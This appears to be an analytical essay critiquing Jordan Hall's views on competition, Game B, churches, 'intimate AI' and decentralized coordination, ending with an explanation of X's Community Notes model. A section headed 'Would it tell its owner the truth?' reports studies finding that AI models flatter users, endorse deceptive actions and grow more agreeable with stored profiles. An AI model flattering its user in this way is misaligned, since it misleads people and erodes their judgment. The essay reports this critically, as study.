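Hall's argument starts with a general who does not know whether the next war will be in a desert or a jungle, and so needs a strategy that works in both. Hall then asks whether some strategy is best across all landscapes, and answers that it would be the best possible version of Boyd's OODA loop. It would perform well now and stay the most able to adapt.

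Competitors closer to this ideal usually beat those further away. Hall's examples are the Roman legion replacing the Greek phalanx, and Napoleon's warfare of manoeuvre defeating the massed formations of Frederick the Great's time. Competition therefore pulls everyone towards the same place, which he calls an attractor. He compares it to the bottom of a funnel, where a dropped ball bearing will end up even though nobody can predict its path. Hall says AI will be drawn to this attractor too, and that it looks pretty good for humans. Rivera, the host, suggested that maybe nobody else shared this view.

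It is doubtful that a single best strategy exists. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method outperforms any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does better on some problems has to do worse on others. Hall could answer that the real world contains only some of the possible problems, and he claims only that his ideal loop wins under most circumstances. But then he has to say which circumstances he means. Strategies can also beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then there is no single best strategy for competitors to move toward.

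Even if Hall is right about all this, the winner wouldn't necessarily be good for humans. He defines the best loop by performance and adaptability, and neither includes human welfare. In his own example, the legion was closer to the ideal than the phalanx, but that didn't help the people Rome conquered. The British were also stronger than the Polynesians, and Hall used that case as a warning.

Hall may be assuming that the best AI will always need people. Language models get their grounding from humans, so a system that kept humans involved might beat one that did not. But Hall also expects companies to add world models and agency as fast as they can, because those are obvious ways to seek an advantage. Each success would make the models less dependent on people. Being needed is also poor protection because it can end, as Hall recognized in 2025 when he described lords discarding the yeoman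 once he was no longer useful.

Hall also argued in the July interview that people have a soul, or *nous*, that language models lack. He expects many people to lose their sense of identity when machines take over work they thought made them human, and then to recover a better one. He also thinks a future can be stable only if people live much more as they did before agriculture. These views give him a picture of a good outcome, but he said they were not the reason for his optimism. They don't explain why competition would produce such a future, or why a soul would protect a person from somebody with a stronger AI.

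The turn is also hard to reconcile with his 2025 account, in which competition drove the disaster and the outcome depended on whether people would choose what is good or go on choosing by "expediency, strategy, power, and fear". In his 2026 account, strategic competition leads to the good outcome by itself. Hall may have found a reason to reverse his view of competition's effect, but he did not give it on No Way Out.

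### "The Coming Great Transition" and Horkan's reply

Hall's 2026 essay "The Coming Great Transition v2.0" comes closer to supplying one. In Horkan's summary, Hall argues that corporations and bureaucracies exist to organize scarce human labour, and that AI makes them too slow. Ideas and software multiply when people share them. Individuals working with AI can do what used to take a department, and networks of them can make decisions faster than a hierarchy. They coordinate through *pistis*, Greek for faith or trust, by which Hall means trust earned through reliability and shared commitments.

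In a follow-up, *The Great Transition*, Hall gives the economic reasoning. Large firms won in the twentieth century because they could afford specialists, because investors found one big company easier to assess than ten thousand small ones, and because an improvement in one branch could spread to all the others. He argues that AI can supply specialist skills cheaply, assess small firms from their operating records, and spread improvements across a network of separate owners. Local businesses would then benefit from knowing their customers and having to protect their reputations.

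If trustworthy people form the fastest networks, competition would reward trustworthiness, and "strategically best" would move somewhat closer to "good for humans". This is probably the most promising version of Hall's argument, but it depends on small networks beating large organizations that use the same AI and also own data centres and factories. Hall himself writes in the follow-up that the new possibility may fall into chaos.

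AI might also be good for only some humans. In *Jordan Hall & The Great Transition*, a thread on the Second Renaissance forum, one participant reports that Hall divides people into "superpowered nodes" and a majority who drift into "Mouse Utopia", a reference to John Calhoun's experiment in which a mouse colony with plenty of food and shelter collapsed socially. The participant objects that Hall overlooks illness, disability, caring duties and unequal education, which limit who can become superpowered. Another participant, who studies business software, disputes Hall's claim that AI will finish off most software companies, arguing that large customers also pay for security, compliance and the safekeeping of old data, which an AI that writes programs cheaply does not replace.

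Horkan accepts that AI will make individuals and small groups far more capable, but expects power to centralize anyway. The early web let anybody publish, and a few companies still came to dominate search, social networking and shopping. He thinks trust will centralize too. As machines produce more of what people read, platforms will need credible humans to vouch for it. He calls these people "legitimacy anchors" and the infrastructure that determines who is trusted the "legitimacy layer". Moderators, experts and influencers would supply the credibility, while the platforms would decide who was visible and who counted as trustworthy. Hall's networks might well form, but somebody else would own the system through which their members found and judged one another.

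On No Way Out, Hall imagined that in the future an AI agent would find its owner a new project each morning, using a record of everything the owner has done and everyone they have worked with. Whoever keeps those records, or writes the formula that scores them, could decide who gets work. Hall expects the system to reward reliability and expose people who only pretend to be effective, but a company that ran it could just as easily favour workers who brought it more revenue.

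Horkan relies heavily on one historical pattern, which may not apply to language models. Leaving a social network is hard because a person's friends have to move too, but people can switch language models on their own. Horkan also concedes that open models and decentralized identity systems could keep any one platform from dominating, if people deliberately build and defend them. Hall's forecast would be more plausible than Horkan's if workers could take their reputation records to a competing service instead of losing them when they left.

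## How does he propose to restore collective reasoning?

Hall's remedies start with individuals and small groups, and he expects any larger order to grow out of them. In 2019 he put his hopes in Game B. By February 2025, after converting to Christianity, he was looking to the church and to an AI that would serve a single person. In July 2026 he added small working teams that personal AI agents would bring together.

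### Personal discipline and small groups

Hall belonged to the original Game B group in 2013, and Rutt credits him on The Jim Rutt Show with first using the terms Game A and Game B. According to an episode outline from Denizen, the group grew out of an attempt to found a political party. Hall remembers the meetings growing from about ten people to 40 or 50. The members then decided they could go no further and dispersed. By 2019, people he had never met were developing the group's ideas on Twitter and Facebook, which he took as evidence that people could collaborate without anyone directing them.

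He told Rutt that Game B was the ability to deal with complexity without resorting to complicated systems, meaning fixed rules and procedures. On Denizen he said the aim was to keep using technology without causing human extinction, and to use it to develop "a more effective collective intelligence".

The preparation is mostly personal. Hall wants people to examine their assumptions, because newcomers who are eager to get going tend to remake Game B to fit what they already believe. Sovereignty also requires them to act on what they care about, yet many people, he says, spend more time on pointless work than with their children and then rationalize it. Rutt's example was someone who takes a stressful job with a 90-minute commute to pay for a BMW. Spending less would presumably also help such a person reason, since someone who can afford to lose a job is freer to tell the boss he is wrong.

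Hall used invented numbers to show Rutt how something so small could overtake the existing order. Game A starts with a million units of power and gains 100,000 at every step, while Game B starts with 10,000 and grows by 10% a step. Hall didn't work out when Game B would pull ahead, but it does so at step 71, with about 8.7 million units to Game A's 8.1 million. This happens only because Game B's growth compounds and Game A's doesn't. If Game A also grew by 10% a step, Game B would stay at 1% of its size. In 2025 Hall himself argued that AI makes growth in the existing order compound.

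He expected Game B to grow faster because hierarchy and bonuses, which suit a factory, get in the way of creative work. Some psychological research supports the point about rewards. But companies with bosses and bonuses built the AI models that Hall now considers more important than the internet. He also required Game B to develop wisdom at least as fast as power, but he offered no way to measure wisdom, so a group could not tell whether it was meeting the requirement.

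### The commons and the church

In the 2025 interview, Hall told Rutt that people arguing over who should govern AI consider only the state and the market. He thinks they overlook an older and more fundamental form of organization, which he calls the commons, or the church.

A commons usually means a resource that people share, such as a village pasture. Hall compares the commons of medieval England to pools left behind as a larger body of water dries up. He says earlier peoples had no word for the commons because they lived entirely inside it. He uses "church" broadly too, for any group bound into a whole by shared cultural and spiritual practices. The ancient Athenians count as a church in this sense because they came together under Athena.

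Hall uses a story from his own life to illustrate how a church helps people think. After he and his partner were baptized, a friend told them they were living in sin because they were not properly married. Hall realized she was right by the standards he had just adopted, and the couple resolved to stay celibate until they married. He could accept the criticism because he trusted her motives and knew she shared his values.

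This is an advantage, since people often dismiss fair criticism because it comes from an opponent. But the friend was holding Hall to a value they both accepted, which is much easier than telling a congregation that one of its values is mistaken. A group like this may be good at noticing when its members fail to live up to its beliefs, but poor at noticing when the beliefs themselves are wrong.

Hall also contrasts living communities with societies held together only by procedures. Like him, the political economist Elinor Ostrom thought people had options besides the state and the market, but her evidence suggests that communities need procedures too. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. The arrangements that lasted had clear boundaries, monitors, and penalties that rose with repeated offences.

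Hall thinks some group will inevitably act as a priesthood for AI, focusing on the hardest questions and guiding everyone else. He thinks the current priesthood is bad. He would prefer one made up of the researchers who joined OpenAI to build something good, and he thinks they could change the direction of AI by taking their skills elsewhere.

### Can AI be aligned with a society?

Hall's case for the church rests partly on an argument about alignment, the problem of making AI act in accordance with human values or intentions. It runs as follows:

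1. AI can be aligned only with something that has a soul, roughly an organizing principle that makes it a whole.
2. Individual people have souls, and so do communities.
3. Humanity as a whole has none, at least so far, and neither do societies.
4. AI can therefore be aligned with a person or a community, but not with humanity or a society.

Rutt objected to the third step. He reads Aristotle as saying that the soul is whatever organizes a living thing, and he compared it to the feedback loops that keep a body stable. Societies also have processes that keep them going, so he saw no reason to deny them a soul. Hall replied that a community is a group that has come together in a way that has a soul, while a society has come together in a way that doesn't. He added that societies live off communities as parasites.

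Rutt then asked about a secular commune of up to 150 people who take their community seriously and worship nothing. Hall thought such a group was probably worshipping something without admitting it, such as money, reason or a guru. Otherwise it was running on inertia, like a curling stone that keeps sliding after the player lets go. Rutt suggested the group could instead rely on a short list of agreements that members reach by consensus and revise as they learn, such as increasing human well-being while leaving enough of nature to flourish. Hall said this was an organizing principle like any other, and that people a thousand years from now might describe it as Game B's god. When Rutt insisted that his principles were provisional and rested on no foundation, Hall answered that relying on provisional rules was itself the foundation, which Rutt said he could accept.

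Hall's conclusion follows from his premises, but much of it comes from his definitions. He defines a society as a group without a soul, so there can be no counterexample to his claim that societies have none. The Jim Rutt Show's episode notes call alignment with humanity "by definition impossible". It would be more useful to know whether a real group, such as the population of Denmark, is a community or a society, but Hall gives no test for deciding.

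His answer to Rutt makes this harder. If a list of revisable agreements can give 150 people a soul, a constitution that citizens care about might do the same for a country. Hall could say that a country needs more than a text, but then he would have to explain what else Rutt's group has. His later use of the word "soul" doesn't settle this, because the notes to The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 342 Worldviews* describe the soul as "the binding of finite and infinite", which is a larger claim than saying that something has an organizing principle, and even harder to check.

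The first premise is also doubtful. A developer doesn't need to find a single set of values that unites humanity before training a model to refuse to help anyone make nerve gas. Hall accepts that people start out with confused and conflicting values, and he wants their AI to help them become consistent. If an AI can start working with a person whose values conflict, it is unclear why it could not do the same with a divided country.

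Hall's argument has a stronger version that doesn't depend on souls. Suppose three residents rank what a town's AI should put first. One prefers roads, then schools, then tax cuts. Another prefers schools, then tax cuts, then roads, and the third prefers tax cuts, then roads, then schools. A majority of two to one favours roads over schools, schools over tax cuts, and tax cuts over roads. Each resident has a clear ranking, but majority voting gives the group no ranking for the AI to follow. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. It can also occur in a close-knit village, and towns deal with it by agreeing on a decision procedure.

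### An AI that serves one person

Since Hall doesn't expect humanity to acquire a soul in time, he proposes to begin with individuals. His "intimate AI" would run on a machine in its owner's home, with hardware that recognizes the owner's body, for example by a fingerprint. It would learn from private material about the owner's life and relationships. Every call and message would go to the AI first, which would act as a much more capable spam filter.

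The AI would also coach its owner, helping them work out what they value, which values come first, and where their conduct falls short. Hall considers this essential because an AI cannot align itself with someone who is at odds with themselves. He expects people who have sorted out their values to connect their AIs with one another's, since ethical people naturally look for ways to cooperate.

Rutt preferred to start with the network. He reminded Hall that in 2013 they had discussed "info agents" that would accompany people and communicate with one another, and he called protecting people from bad information a trillion-dollar opportunity. He wanted his agent to be one node among the agents of people he trusted. Hall replied that an ethical network needs ethical people, so the individual has to come first.

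Rutt's order seems better for defending against deception. A careful fraudster can send each person a message that looks harmless on its own, but if a thousand agents compare the messages and find the same bank details in supposedly personal requests, the fraud is obvious. Hall's order makes more sense for coaching, which depends on knowing one person well.

Hall admitted that his friends ran DeepSeek's R1 model on a very big computer. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 336 gigabytes, while a top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Most people would need a smaller model. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on one such card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. As of late 2026, many of the best downloadable models are far too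 large for a home computer, and even these are still some months behind the leading commercial models.

This lag would matter little for sorting messages or keeping a diary. It matters more for Hall's claim that the filter would be at least a match for whatever attacked it, because a criminal can rent a newer model than the one in the victim's home. The filter has some advantages that don't depend on intelligence. For example, it could refuse to release money until the owner had rung a relative back on a number the owner already had.

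He also expected private data to make the AI better than any general model, even at writing software, which is unlikely. Someone who wrote 10,000 words a day for 40 years would produce 146 million words, or roughly 200 million of the word fragments that models train on. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion. A personal record could teach an AI how its owner likes to work and whom they trust, but it would add almost nothing to the AI's knowledge of programming.

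Hall told Rutt that if people chose to build a private AI, a plausible first product could be in use within 12 months, or by early 2026. OpenClaw, a partly similar open-source assistant that people install on their own computers, became popular early that year. It can keep its records locally and act on its owner's messages, but many users connect it to a commercial model in a data centre, and it doesn't retrain itself on their lives. One participant in the *Jordan Hall & The Great Transition* thread dismissed it as a joke for serious business use. Hall does not seem to have switched to a private AI himself. In July 2026 he told No Way Out that he was spending $1,000 a month on various AI systems, and he spoke of his personal agent in the future tense.

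### Would it tell its owner the truth?

An AI that serves only its owner can still give bad advice by agreeing too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared answers from 11 leading models with answers from people. They found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

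In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants also rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. These results complicate Hall's expectation that people will pay for intimate AI because it is more useful to them and feels safe. If customers mistake flattery for usefulness, competition between sellers will produce more of it.

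The problem may get worse when the AI knows its owner well. Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of AI conversations from 38 people for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). Giving models a stored profile of the user produced the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% rise for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample was small and the models are now old, but the finding is relevant because Hall wants his AI to have a detailed profile of its user.

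Owners could check for flattery by describing the same quarrel twice, once from each side. An AI that takes the narrator's side both times is no use as a judge. Owners could also ask a friend who knows both parties. Hall's story about his marriage is a good argument for this, because his friend told him something unwelcome that he had not asked about.

### Small teams and the Divine Economy

By July 2026 Hall had an idea of how people with such agents might work together. He told No Way Out that all large organizations would disappear, and that people would form squads of three, five or eight, solve a problem and disband. Someone might work with one team for three days and another for the next three. He compared the change to moving from a 1950s army to special forces.

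A personal agent would match its owner with a project each morning. In Hall's example, the owner tells an agent called Samuel what they feel like doing. Samuel reports which ideas are ready to be worked on, negotiates with other agents and brings back three invitations based on the owner's record.

Existing rating systems suggest that such records can lose their value. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden found in *Reputation Inflation* (2022) that scores on an online labour market rose over time, partly because employers felt pressure not to harm the workers they rated. A record of what people delivered would be harder to inflate than a star rating. But newcomers have no record, and a member of a three-day team may avoid raising an awkward doubt if every colleague's reaction is recorded.

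"The Coming Great Transition v2.0" gives the principle behind these networks. A participant in the Second Renaissance thread quotes Hall's claim that *pistis*, or earned trust, "is the only mechanism that enables scalable coordination without centralized control". Prices are an obvious counterexample. When a drought makes wheat expensive, bakers on another continent use less of it without knowing or trusting the farmers, although they must still trust money and contracts.

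In *The Great Transition*, Hall turns the principle into a plan he calls the Divine Economy, which he wants churches to adopt. Members would share free, open-source AI agents for accounting, legal basics, marketing and other business tasks. The church would help people discover their vocation, the work God made them for. In Hall's example, a 25-year-old church member runs a window-washing business for eighteen months, then asks for $10,000 to expand. An investor's AI finds steady growth in the records the member's agents keep, the congregation vouches for him, and the investor approves the money with a click.

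Hall chose the church over a commercial platform because "a platform extracts" rent, data and dependency from its users. Congregations can wait longer for results than most investors, and they include people who already know one another outside business. One reader of the essay asked which church he meant, and why it would be less corrupt than a government or a corporation. The critic in the Second Renaissance thread who faulted Hall for overlooking illness and unequal education notes that the plan also leaves out people who don't belong to the right kind of congregation. The critic adds that cooperatives or public services could use the same technology.

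The critic worries most about a third essay, on healing. According to the critic, Hall proposes that churches use religious freedom law to offer members experimental treatments outside medical regulation. This would remove the outside check that people need most when a trusted group is wrong. Members who know and trust one another can still misjudge a drug, and a controlled trial can reveal the mistake.

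### A procedure for people who disagree

Hall's remedies require people to share values, or at least to trust one another, before they reason together. Rules may partly substitute for shared values or trust, as they seem to on Wikipedia. The newsletter essay *Why you can't police collective intelligence* quotes Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, who says the site's "greatest challenge was getting strangers on the Internet to trust each other". Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, requires even less trust.

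Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X doesn't simply publish the notes with the most votes. Its basic model predicts each rating as

rating = μ + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

Here μ is the average across all ratings, and *i*(rater) is how generous a rater is. The two *f* terms represent viewpoint, which the software infers from who tends to agree with whom, so nobody has to declare a party. The remaining term, *i*(note), is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint. In the basic version, X shows a note to everyone when this score reaches about 0.4.

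Suppose 300 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning volunteers rate two notes, with these invented results:

| Note | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Share of all votes | Average of the two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks a Republican senator | 270 of 300 (90%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 70% | 50% |
| Links to the full budget figures | 195 of 300 (65%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 65% | 65% |

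A majority vote would favour the mocking note. The model attributes most of that note's support to the raters' viewpoints and scores the budget figures higher, roughly in line with the last column. Disagreement among the raters is useful here because approval from people who usually disagree is better evidence than approval from one side.

In *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (2025), Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that posts received about 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes after a note appeared than they would have without one. The reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller, because notes often appear after most people have seen the post. More than 90% of proposed notes never reach the public, many because too few people with different viewpoints rate them helpful.

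Hall could reply that Community Notes depends on volunteers who care about the truth, and that they learned to care in families and churches. That may be true, but the volunteers don't need to belong to the same family or church. He could also object that Community Notes only corrects individual posts. A note can correct a misquoted budget figure, but the town still has to decide what to cut. People in opposing camps can also agree on something false, and X can change the formula at any time.
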